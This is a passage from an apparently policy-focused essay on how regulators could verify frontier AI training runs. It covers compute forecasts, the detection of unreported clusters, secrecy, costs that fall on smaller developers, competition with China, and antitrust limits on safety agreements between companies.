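Some parts of a forecast are easy to check. Belfield points out that the dates, compute, amount of data and expected ability should fit together, because scaling laws link them. Run X's cluster could do about 2.1 × 10^27 operations in 120 days at full speed. If its company reported a run of 4 × 10^26, an official could see that the chips would run at 19% of full speed and ask why the company had reserved so many. The company also couldn't plausibly report four times the compute of its previous model and no gain in ability.

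An outsider would find it far harder to check the 11% chance of crossing the cyber threshold, because that figure depends on a debatable standard deviation and on a test the company ran itself. An authority could set the same method and cut-off for every company. It could also retest the previous model, which requires access but no forecasting skill.

An authority could find out sooner than any one company whether forecasts were too low, because it would see every company's forecasts. If companies had filed ten forecasts of a 10% chance that a model would cross the threshold, and four of the models had crossed it, the forecasts were probably too low. Had they been accurate, the chance of at least four crossings would be about 1%, assuming the cases were independent. One company would need years to collect ten results, but an authority watching the whole industry might have them in one or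 two, and could then require every company to raise its estimates.

### How anyone would know about a run

All these schemes rely first on companies reporting their own runs. An authority can check for unreported runs by looking for the computing clusters. Run X's cluster would draw about 280 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. Belfield notes that satellite images can show gas turbines and connections to power plants. The 2024 American reporting proposal covered training runs and also clusters above 10^20 operations a second, half the peak speed of Run X's cluster.

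Finding a cluster doesn't show what it is used for. In January 2025 Belfield thought that a one-gigawatt site would make economic sense only for frontier training. A site's size is weaker evidence of training now that companies need so many chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies could use 70% of their computing power for this. To tell training from other work, an authority needs people or records inside the company. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors.

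Reinforcement learning on an old base model would be the hardest kind of training run to find. It could use fewer chips over a longer period, at a site that also serves customers, and the company could truthfully say that it wasn't pretraining a model.

### Secrecy

Companies will resist publishing much of this. Start dates and compute figures help rivals guess when a model will come out, what it cost and how good it will be, and rivals may change their own plans to beat it. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only the government which of RAND's security levels it has reached.

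Reporting security plans to the government would give it secrets worth stealing. If a foreign intelligence service obtained a file showing that the company behind Run X won't reach SL4 until October, it would know to attack before then. An authority that collects such files needs good security itself and should probably hold as few of them as it can.

Disclosure can also create legal and competitive problems. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might not be free to publish its perplexity scores, because American securities law restricts what a company can say just after listing its shares and investors could ask why the scores weren't in its prospectus. OpenAI published its own scores and admitted that this showed competitors more clearly where it stood. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid some of these problems, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator.

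### Incumbents

InfoCom reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies stay ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else.

Part of this worry is cost. If a full approval review cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would add about 0.6% to Run X's chip bill of $1.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour, but 50% to the bill for a run that used $20 million of chips. A high threshold, which OpenAI proposed in 2023, protects small developers from this cost, and SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But the price of computing falls, so a threshold fixed in FLOP will cover smaller companies every year unless lawmakers raise it.

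A limit on capability would have the opposite effect. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a company already near it would have to stop, while Microsoft, at 0.819, could keep improving. Under the rough scaling law used for Run X, Microsoft could increase its effective compute more than twentyfold before reaching the limit. So Gomez's objection is strongest against rules with high fixed costs and standards that the largest companies draft themselves.

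### Rivals abroad

Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would answer this by lengthening the American lead so that companies have time to be careful. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, protect weights and research secrets, and act against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's output. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

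This is plausible, but it assumes that Chinese progress depends heavily on American work. The Chinese government doesn't accept Amodei's reasoning. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". An international authority like the one OpenAI imagined in 2023 would need both governments to take part. So far they have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

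How much the objection matters depends on what the outside body does. Requiring notice would barely delay a country, but refusing frontier runs for years could lose it a real lead. A hold like Run X's falls in between, and Trump's argument leaves out one of its benefits. If a foreign state copies the weights, it also gains the three months the company saved by starting early.

### Agreements between companies

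Companies could agree on limits without waiting for governments. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks. But according to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that American courts might treat coordination between the leading companies as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought an exemption was unnecessary.

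The competition-law risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Belfield thinks that publishing sensitive information or giving it to a government shouldn't raise competition concerns, while sharing it privately between competitors might. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only what is necessary or by going through a third party. Agreeing on a perplexity test looks fairly safe. A promise by the largest developers not to build any model with a perplexity better than 0.70 until they all meet a milestone is much closer to what the lawyers described, even if the reason is good.

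A limit set by law would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with its rivals. American law also generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for a rule that benefits them. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore ask Congress for a common limit with less legal risk than if they agreed on one themselves.
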